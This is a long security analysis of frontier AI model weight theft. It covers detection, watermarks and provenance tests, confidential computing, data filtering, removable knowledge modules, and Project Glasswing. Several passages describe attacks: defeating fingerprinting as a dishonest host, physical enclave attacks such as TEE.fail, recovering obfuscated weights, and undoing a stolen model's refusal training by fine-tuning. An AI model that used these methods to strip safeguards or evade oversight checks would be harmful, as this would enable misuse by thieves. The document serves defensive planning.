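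Keeping logs for a long time mostly helps after an alarm, when the developer needs to know which models an intruder could have read. Old logs can also reveal thefts that no alert caught, but only if someone searches them. Mandiant recommends doing this routinely, for example by ranking actions by how often they occur and examining the rare ones. It also recommends setting an alert for any machine that unexpectedly stops sending logs, since intruders often switch logging off, and regularly testing that important machines are sending the expected logs.

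### Decoys

A decoy is a file, password or server that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any use of it is suspicious, so decoys produce far fewer false alarms than access monitoring.

The use of decoy files to trace intruders predates the web. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, noticed an intruder searching for military secrets. Stoll filled an account with invented documents about the US missile defence programme. The intruder stayed connected reading them long enough for engineers to trace the call to Hanover in West Germany, where a group of hackers was selling what it found to the KGB.

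The most useful decoys for protecting weights are probably false keys and passwords, because a thief usually needs several real ones to reach the file. If a password vault like those that BRICKSTORM's operators broke into held three working keys to the weights and nine decoys, and an intruder couldn't tell them apart, the first key they tried would have a 75% chance of raising the alarm. A developer can also plant a decoy model, such as a large file of meaningless numbers. A thief might spend weeks copying it and discover that it's fake only when they try to run it.

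Decoys work badly against insiders, who know which files their colleagues use. A patient hacker can also learn this by watching which keys the real servers request. If decoys stopped half the thefts by hackers in the middle scenario and no others, the total rate would fall from 0.3 to about 0.25 a year and the median secrecy time would rise from 2.3 to 2.8 years, a modest gain from a measure that costs very little.

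### Warnings from intelligence agencies

About a third of victims learn of an intrusion from an outsider. In state espionage, the outsider best placed to detect the theft may be an intelligence agency that has broken into the thief's own network. According to Dutch press reports in 2018, the Netherlands' AIVD did this to the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014, watched it attack the US State Department, and warned the Americans during the attack.

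A warning from an intelligence agency can reach a developer whose own monitoring has failed completely. But an agency sees only the groups it has penetrated, and it may delay a warning or keep it vague to protect its source. The recipient also has to believe the warning. When the FBI telephoned the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 to say that Russian hackers were in its network, the technician who took the call wasn't sure the caller was really an agent, and the hackers stayed for months. A developer can avoid this failure by agreeing with the agency in advance who will call whom, and by having staff with security clearances who can hear the details.

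### Marks hidden in the weights

If the thief gets away with a copy, the developer may still recognise it later. A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. Brown and colleagues tested one that holds 128 bits, enough to record the time and the data centre or server. If every site's copy carries its own mark, the developer can tell from a stolen file where and when the thief took it.

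The method makes tiny changes to many randomly chosen weights in one layer, following a secret pattern. Let R be the number of weights changed and σ their standard deviation. Each weight moves by 6σ/√R, which for a million weights is only 0.6% of σ. To read one bit, the owner adds up the weights according to the secret pattern. The changes all add in the same direction and total 6σ√R, while the ordinary variation largely cancels out, leaving about σ√R. The bit therefore stands out by six standard deviations, although no single weight looks unusual.

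Adding the mark took about 0.1 seconds on one chip, so a developer could give each copy a new mark every day. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens and recovered the whole record. Fewer than 3% of the stored bits had flipped, and an error-correcting code repaired them. The margin for error may be small, because a code of that size can normally repair only about 1.4% of the bits.

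This was a mild test, since Brown and colleagues retrained a model on about 800 times as many tokens (a billion) in their own compression experiment. They don't report whether the mark survives that retraining or the compression before it, and they didn't test deliberate removal.

*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work on the family of methods that Brown and colleagues extend, and describes overwriting as a potent attack. In overwriting, the thief adds a new mark by the same process. Pruning, or deleting less important weights, can also erase a mark, but deleting enough of them often badly damages the model. *EditMark* (2025) reports the same trade-off for its own method. *PathMark* (2026) reports that about 90% of its mark was still readable after 25% pruning.

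*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) reports the most thorough of the recent tests. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Liu and colleagues give each customer's copy a different mark that changes the routing when the owner enters a secret phrase. They identified the right copy every time among 10,000. When they deleted the least-used half of the experts in the marked layers, they could identify only 12% to 73% of copies from the routing, depending on the model. Reading the mark directly from the altered weights still worked every time.

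The method also addresses a thief who steals several marked copies and averages them to blur the marks. It assigns the codes so that an average of up to a chosen number of copies can still be traced to at least one of them. This matters when defending against a spy who stays inside and takes a fresh copy every month.

Watermarking methods assume that the thief has too little computing power to retrain the model on a large scale, but a state has enough. They also assume that the unmarked original stays secret, since anyone who has both versions can compare them and find the mark. If a developer marks the copies on its public servers but stores an unmarked master copy, the master copy becomes the better target. The developer would have to mark every copy, starting with the files saved during training.

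### Testing whether one model comes from another

Some tests don't need a mark added to the model beforehand, so they also work for models that thieves have already taken. If the owner has both sets of weights, these tests can show with near certainty whether the models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the fact that training starts from random numbers, which leaves the small computing units in each layer in an arbitrary order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, the paired units have the same position in both, whereas in unrelated models the pairing is random.

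Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs of models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One model in those pairs had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its parent's original training. They also confirmed that the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 descends from Meta's Llama 2.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which pairs the units twice, using two parts of the layer that any such shuffle should change in the same way. It still found the relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers of a larger model had gone into a smaller, pruned one. It lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but it raised none on the 141 pairs of unrelated models.

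The owner rarely has the weights of a suspected copy and may have to rely on asking it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. A model that makes the same odd mistakes is probably related to the original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared the answers of more than 600 small models and identified 80–90% of the derived ones. Of the models it flagged, 5–10% were unrelated.

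*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model derives from the owner's, based on the order of the training data. Models predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Because the owner shuffled the training examples, a suspect model that predicts the later ones better is very unlikely to do so by coincidence. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a link arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The three models for which the evidence was weakest had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

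Tests that rely on asking the suspect model questions are much less reliable when its host tries to evade them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, acted as a dishonest host and defeated ten published fingerprinting methods, with success rates of 65% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to avoid detection, which is reasonable for a company that carelessly reuses someone else's model but not for an intelligence service.

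### Recognising text from a stolen model

An owner who has only text that the suspect published can still test whether the text came from a model derived from the owner's, using a method from Kuditipudi and colleagues. The owner repeats the end of the training run with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained ones. A few hundred tokens were enough in small experiments. But repeating even 1% of a frontier training run is expensive, and the test lost power once the suspect had fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

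te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, instead train three secret experts to prefer words from a secret list. The owner runs the suspect text through the marked model to find where those experts would have acted, then checks whether the next words come from the list unusually often. This lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, though it made the models' text 14% less predictable by a standard measure. With only 100 tokens of text, the method detected about half of the samples.

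The next table compares the main methods. A rate "at 1%" means the researchers set the test to flag about one innocent case in a hundred.

| Source | What the owner needs | Success rate | After changes to the model or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Suspect's weights, and a mark added beforehand | Full record recovered | Survives light fine-tuning; removal untested |
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs | Survives long fine-tuning and pruning, but not distillation |
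| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to questions | 87.8% at 1% | Holds for ordinary changes; deliberate evasion untested |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Published text, and a mark added beforehand | 92.5% at 1% | 60–66% after fine-tuning, 79–81% after distillation, 35–57% after paraphrasing |

The last row may be optimistic. When Liu and colleagues tried the same method on five models, they could decode an average of only 18.5% of the mark's code positions. The last row uses a different measure, but the gap is large enough to justify a third test.

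A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for searching the internet, since a scan of a million innocent posts would flag about 10,000. It is low enough for checking a single suspect. If 100 posts from one source were all paraphrased output from the stolen model, the test should flag at least 35 of them, compared with about one if they were all innocent.

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that anyone stole the weights. The mark passes to a model trained on the original's outputs, so the test would also flag the model of a company that had distilled the original through ordinary customer accounts. This is a problem for a planner, because distillation is common and calls for a different response. Te Lintelo and colleagues count it as a strength, because they want to protect the owner's property. Zhu and colleagues' test separates theft from distillation, since it treats a distilled model as independent,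 but it requires the suspect's weights.

### When the thief shows nobody anything

All of these methods require access to the stolen model's answers or weights, but an intelligence service can run the model inside a closed network for years without anyone outside seeing either.

Some uses of a stolen model leave traces, such as propaganda posts, phishing emails and malicious code on other people's machines. But the thief can translate or paraphrase the text first, and code leaves less room for a watermark than prose because the model has less freedom in its choice of words. The developer would also have to obtain the material and think to test it. Suppose one state thief in five lets the model's text out, the developer tests one such source in ten, and the test works 60% of the time. The developer would then recognise about 1% of the thefts. These numbers are guesses, but with the same first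 two figures, even a perfect test would raise the result only to 2%.

Watermarks are therefore most useful against thieves who sell, publish or openly deploy a model. To detect a secret theft by a state, the developer depends on catching the intruder inside its own network or being told by a friendly agency.

### What the timing of detection changes

An alarm during the copying can stop the theft before it is complete if the response is fast enough. On a fast connection, the copying may take less than half an hour, which is too little time to reach an engineer and agree on a response. The system therefore has to act automatically, but if it cuts off a server, a false alarm also cuts off that server's customers. Automatically slowing the outgoing data is less disruptive. Reducing the speed to a tenth would give staff ten times as long to investigate.

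Once a thief has copied a model, the speed of detection determines how many later models the thief also gets. Suppose the developer finishes a new model every six months and the thief takes each one until discovered. At the rate at which BRICKSTORM intrusions were discovered, the thief would end up with 2.7 models on average, including the first. The average would be about 1.5 at the rate for espionage in general, and almost exactly one at the 14-day median for all intrusions.

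News of a theft also becomes less useful as the model ages. If a model's value halves every six months, it retains 63% of that value after 122 days, the median time to detect espionage, and 22% after 393 days. A government that learns of the theft after 122 days can still respond while the model holds most of its value. If a copy surfaces, a watermark can narrow the inquiry from everyone who had access during the past year to those who could reach one site on one day. The watermark identifies the copy, not the thief, so investigators would still have to work out who took it.

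A developer with poor detection can't learn much from a year without an alarm. At 0.3 thefts a year, such a year lowers the estimated chance that a theft happened from 26% to 20% if the developer would notice only 30% of thefts. If it would notice 90%, the estimate falls to about 3%, and the developer can reasonably plan as though it still has the only copy.

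## Making a stolen copy less useful

A developer that can't count on noticing a theft can still prepare for one. It can encrypt the weights so that a copied file won't run on anyone else's machines, or train the model without the abilities it would least like a thief to have. Encryption stops helping once the thief has the key, but the thief would still have to find a way to add the missing abilities.

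### How confidential computing works

Encrypting stored weights is easy, but a chip needs the decrypted weights to compute a reply. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing runs the computation in an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates. The operating system and the hosting company's administrators can't read that memory, and debugging tools don't work inside the enclave.

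Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can run a model this way on another company's servers. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. The process has six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and can then keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A server starts an enclave, and the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded there.
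3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
4. The enclave sends the attestation to a separate key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs.
5. If both are in order, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Nobody else can open the message, because the private key never leaves the enclave.
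6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Most of a large model's computation runs on AI chips rather than on the server's main processor, so the protection has to cover those chips too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's recent chips start up in a protected state and encrypt data that travels between the processor and the AI chips, and between AI chips. They release the keys for those connections only after the attestations are verified.

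Confidential computing seems to slow a system only slightly. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system, though this is the seller's best case. It also describes a protected area that spans all 72 AI chips in a Vera Rubin rack, more than enough to hold a model the size of Kimi K3. Eleven cloud companies, including Microsoft and CoreWeave, are adopting NVIDIA's version, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Amazon and Google also offer confidential computing systems.

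Brown and colleagues' calculations assume a thief who has broken into the servers, reads unencrypted weights there, and hides them in the model's replies. If the enclave works, it would stop this thief, who would find only encrypted data and have nothing useful to send out.

Encryption also lets the developer disable some stolen copies. If a thief has taken only the encrypted file, the developer can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy the old key. The stolen file is then unreadable unless somebody copied the old key first or later breaks the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief might store the file and wait for a better computer or a mathematical breakthrough. If the model's value halves every six months, a thief who waits five years gets about a thousandth of the original value, though some of the harm the model could enable might not decline with time.

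### Where the key is kept

The most convenient place for the key is the hosting company's own key service. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there can change the access rules and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. The hosting company could do the same. A developer can avoid this by running a key service on its own machines, but it then has to build the service securely and protect the connection to it.

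The strictest arrangement puts the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND effectively requires this for SL4 and SL5. This arrangement is difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage in which to keep a key. For a particularly dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. That would suit a model for internal use better than a public chatbot, whose servers may restart and need the key again at any time.

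An attestation proves that an approved program is running, but the program may still have flaws. If the developer fixes a flaw but doesn't withdraw approval of the old version, a thief can run the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. An intruder who controls the computers that build the program can also plant a leak in it before anyone approves it. To guard against that, two parties can build the program separately from the same source code and check that the results are identical.

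The largest gap is before the model reaches an enclave, because developers usually train and study models outside enclaves, where staff and software need readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copies once the model is ready for use or training inside an enclave from the start. Until a developer does one of these, keys tied to hardware mainly protect released models, though a thief gains the most from an unreleased one. SL5 facilities mainly protect unreleased models, so the two measures cover different stages.

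### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Chipmakers designed enclaves to withstand a hostile operating system, but did not promise that they would stop someone with physical access to the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, says customers must trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to tamper with the chips. The host is usually the same company whose software the enclave is supposed to keep out.

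Researchers have repeatedly shown how much depends on that trust. In 2025 a team at the Belgian university KU Leuven extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a home-made device that cost less than 50 euros. The attack, called Battering RAM, needs only limited access to the server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven. In October 2025 another group published TEE.fail, an attack that works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. Nvidia's protection relies on those processors to verify the system, so the attack also undermines the AI chips' attestations, SecurityWeek reported.

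Intel and AMD say they do not promise protection against physical attacks. Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The companies are right about what they promised, but Schneier's point matters more to a developer that rents its data centres, because the hosting company's technicians are among the people an enclave should exclude. The TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier's post. It also requires control of the operating system, which an outside hacker working with a technician could provide.

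These attacks therefore help dishonest staff at a hosting company, a state that can enter a data centre on its own territory, and anyone who can intercept servers on their way to a customer. They don't directly help a hacker who has only a network connection. But some of the extracted keys sign attestations. A thief could buy a server, extract its signing key and use it to make an ordinary machine look like a genuine enclave. A key service that accepts any genuine chip might then send the thief the key to the weights, so key services should accept only machines the developer has registered.

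A 2026 attack on Intel's enclaves requires no physical access. A malicious cloud operator, or a hacker who has taken over the host machine, can use it to trace which parts of memory a protected program is using. The researchers say on their site, TDXRay, that the attack doesn't read encrypted memory directly. It is probably a poor way to obtain terabytes of weights, but it could reveal other things about what the enclave is doing. AMD also places such techniques outside its security promise in its own statement, *TDXRay*.

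AMD has added a start-up check in response to BadRAM, an earlier attack of the same kind. But RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include enclaves that resist physical attack, and current products don't meet them on their own, so the developer has to add guards, locked racks and searches for tampering. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with fixed software and very limited connections, which would suit national security work better than general use.

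### Splitting or altering the weights

A developer can split a key so that no single person or site holds all of it. A standard method divides the key into five parts so that any three can rebuild it but any two reveal nothing. A thief then has to bribe or coerce three people instead of one. This works well for backups and encrypted disks in transit, but it doesn't protect a running model, because the chip needs the complete key to decrypt the weights.

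The developer could also split the model itself, with the first half of its layers in one data centre and the rest in another. A thief would have to break into both to get a working copy. The split would slow the model down, and the delay would grow with the distance between the sites. If they were 1,000 kilometres apart, each token would require a round trip of about ten milliseconds through optical fibre. A model that normally produces a token every 20 milliseconds would need 30, which would cut the speed of each user's replies by a third. If both sites ran the same software, the security gain would be smaller, since one flaw could let a thief into both. A well-equipped thief with half of the layers might also be able to retrain the missing ones.

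Cryptographers have stronger methods, in which no machine ever holds the readable weights. In multi-party computation, several computers work on scrambled shares of the weights and combine only the results. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, say both are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use. A hundredfold slowdown would turn a ten-second reply into a wait of about 17 minutes.

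Other schemes publish altered weights that are supposed to conceal the originals. The altered model produces the right answers but runs slowly. TaylorMLP, the best known of these schemes, replaces many of a model's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a more complicated function. Legitimate users get a free version that is up to eight times slower, and the developer keeps the fast one.

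Yang and colleagues define three security properties for such schemes. The weakest is that nobody can recover the original weights with reasonable resources. A stronger one is that nobody can run the released model much faster than the developer intended. Another is that someone who has two original models can't tell which of them a released version came from. A scheme that lets people recover the original weights lacks all three properties, because they could run those weights at full speed or compare them with the two models.

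TaylorMLP lacks even the weakest property. On six models with up to 13 billion weights, Yang and colleagues recovered more than 99.7% of the altered weights to within 1% of their true values. The most expensive attack took under ten minutes and cost 22 cents.

Even if no one broke a scheme of this kind, it would do little against a state. The 140,000 smuggled chips that could run 3,500 copies of a very large model would still run about 440 copies at an eighth of the speed, which is enough for intelligence work. The developer would also have to keep the original weights to serve its customers at full speed, and a thief would look for those instead.

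### Why a thief can remove refusals

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters that check what goes in and comes out. A thief who steals the weights doesn't get the filters, which run on the developer's servers. The stolen model will still refuse at first, but refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, and the thief can train it further on a modest number of examples until it stops refusing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that others have consistently undone existing protections within a few hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights.

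A thief who adapts a stolen model to another language or a new task could remove some safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The protection quickly stopped working after they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. In TAR, a prominent method that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates a thief's retraining and adjusts the weights so that retraining has little effect. Two later studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that TAR did poorly against retraining. It also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments, partly because it needs so much computing power.

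*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences against retraining can fail against simpler attacks that involve no retraining, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, reports that researchers use such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. A planner should therefore treat a claim of tamper resistance as applying only to the attacks the defence has been tested against.

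### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something, a thief has to teach it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, they filtered out documents related to biological weapons, using a keyword list that flagged any document with two or more suspicious terms, about 8% of them. In one version they deleted every flagged document. In another, they had a small language model check the flagged documents for the last part of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

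The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions testing knowledge related to bioweapons. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, which makes guessing harder, they scored no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects, including ordinary biology, didn't fall noticeably.

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated a thief's attempt to restore the filtered knowledge. They retrained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, and the filtered models still had far less of that knowledge than the unfiltered one. The best earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

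Retraining is not much of an obstacle for a state, however. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the same amount of retraining would cost around $40,000 if the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The relatively harmless collection of texts and questions they used had cost its creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble, though a government weapons programme may already have it.

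Filtering individual words can be more precise than deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. A model trained after deleting whole documents matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The word-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but kept their performance in biology and other subjects.

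The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned during training, not how much more computing power a thief would need to restore the knowledge. But the factor grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models. The word-level filter also withstood deliberate retraining about ten times better than a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

### Knowledge the developer can remove

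Filters miss some dangerous text, and the knowledge they do remove is unavailable to trusted vaccine researchers as well as thieves. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the approach and tested it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed an improved version in a research programme run by Anthropic (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, they updated only the reserved weights. They switched the reserved weights off for some of the other articles so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

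The method works well despite labelling mistakes, because unlabelled biology text tends to change the reserved weights too. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about one million Spanish tokens.

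Shilov and colleagues also measured how much training a thief would need to restore the model's knowledge of biology. It took 350 training steps, or 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds as much as the roughly 137 million tokens in the original training data. A model trained on strictly filtered data also took 350 steps, while one that had learned biology and then undergone a standard forgetting procedure took 50. The method made training about 5–6% less efficient. They stress that their models were far smaller than frontier ones and that they measured text prediction instead of dangerous abilities.

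Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues later extended the idea to several subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), they gave a model with 800 million weights separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch on any combination of modules for a particular customer. In tests on models with 50 million to five billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and the effect grew with the size of the model. One training run replaced the five that separate filtered models would have required. The simulated thief had only about half a million tokens for retraining, and Roland and colleagues expect someone with more data to recover part of the knowledge.

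Removable modules protect against theft only if the developer stores them separately from the rest of the model. A thief who copies the complete model gets every module too. The developer would have to put the reduced version on its public servers and keep the dangerous modules on a much more secure system with few users.

The modules are also much easier to steal than a whole model. In the experiment, each one held about 6% as many weights as the full model. At that ratio, a module for a two-terabyte model would take up about 120 gigabytes. A thief copying at one gigabit per second could take it in 16 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the whole model. The secure site would therefore need a lower limit on outgoing data.

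### Putting the missing ability back

A thief can also give the model documents about whatever it doesn't know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that a model can regain missing abilities through online search. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well only with the summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood a thief who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

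This weakness matters less when the thief doesn't know which documents to look for. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can search for the information could also read it without the model. A state with its own weapons scientists can choose the documents, check the answers and write new training material. Filtering is more effective against a small group that downloads a leaked model and lacks that expertise.

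O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. General hacking skill seems closer to the second kind. A model finds a flaw in a program by reading the code and working out what it does, and customers pay for the same ability when they ask it to fix the flaw. Removing that ability would mean removing much of the code from the training data, which would also remove the product's value to programmers.

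The cybersecurity module in Roland and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this. It held what the model had learned from cybersecurity papers, and the experiment tested how well the model could predict such papers. A model without the module might still be good at finding mistakes in code. Skill at AI research is even harder to separate, since it combines programming, mathematics and planning experiments. Banerjee considers models that speed up research the most valuable to steal, so filtering is least useful against the thefts that would most benefit a rival state.

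### Which thieves each measure stops

| Measure | Stops or hinders | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with keys tied to hardware | Hackers who copy stored files or take over a server's operating system | Insiders who use readable copies, and people who can tamper with the hardware |
| A key split among several holders | A thief who can bribe or coerce only one or two of them | Anyone who can read the weights while the model runs |
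| Altered weights (TaylorMLP) | People who don't know how to recover the originals | Anyone who repeats the published attack |
| Refusals and tamper-resistant training | People who use the stolen model as it is | Anyone who can retrain it |
| Filtered training data | Small groups without specialists or suitable data | States with their own experts |
| Removable modules | The same small groups, if the modules are stored elsewhere | Anyone who steals the modules too |

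Of these measures, only encryption with keys tied to hardware is likely to reduce the rate of successful theft by much. If it stopped three-quarters of the thefts through hacking and partners in the middle scenario, but none by insiders, the total rate would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 thefts a year, and the median time before someone had a usable copy would double from 2.3 years to 4.6. Insiders would then account for two-thirds of the remaining risk, so the next improvement would have to come from letting fewer people access readable weights.

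Filtering the training data reduces the harm from particular uses without changing that rate. It is most valuable in a public leak, when thousands of people with no access to a laboratory or a specialist get the model at once. It can also limit the harm from biological knowledge that stays dangerous for years. But a developer has to decide on filtering before training starts and can't apply it to a model that has already been stolen.

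## Using the time gained and responding to a known theft

Delaying a theft only postpones the harm unless somebody uses the extra months to prepare. Software makers can fix the flaws that a thief would use the model to find, and utilities can take old control systems off the internet.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It starts when frontier models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when models with the same ability are widely available. Toner thinks governments should use the buffer instead of trying to make it permanent. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any given ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple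 of years.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear weapons depend on a physical bottleneck. Enforcing the rules still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

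Many of the preparations Toner suggests don't involve AI. Governments could teach infrastructure operators about coming attacks, plan how the economy would recover from one, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Weight security gives governments more time to prepare by delaying the end of the buffer, as does better forecasting, which starts the buffer earlier and doesn't require secrecy. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, and doesn't present it as a solution to AI systems escaping human control.

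Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability, given how widely it has spread. They divide the measures into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. If a hacking model were stolen, a hospital could avoid some attacks by disconnecting old equipment, defend against others by patching its software, and restore its records from backups after any that succeed. Backups help even when the thief uses a flaw that nobody else knows about.

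### Project Glasswing

The fullest attempt to use such a buffer began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it let organisations that maintain important software use the model to find flaws in that software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". The programme started with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

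Outside tests supported part of Anthropic's reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

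Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the count of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000 by October.

Fixing them was much slower, especially in open-source software, where maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and published a running count. The table's May figure for fixes comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the later rows come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

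| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's open-source findings | Confirmed or marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

VulnCheck, a security company, called the result a "staggering failure". Responding to the May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier had already complained that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic refused to release details. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity.

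The count of 217 covers only Anthropic's own open-source scans, so it is too low for the programme as a whole, although Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents it as the programme's total. Mozilla alone fixed more than that in a single release, and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Most of the 37,966 findings were still private, so many maintainers may not have heard about theirs. Still, companies fixing their own code are in a different position from volunteers fixing everyone's, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

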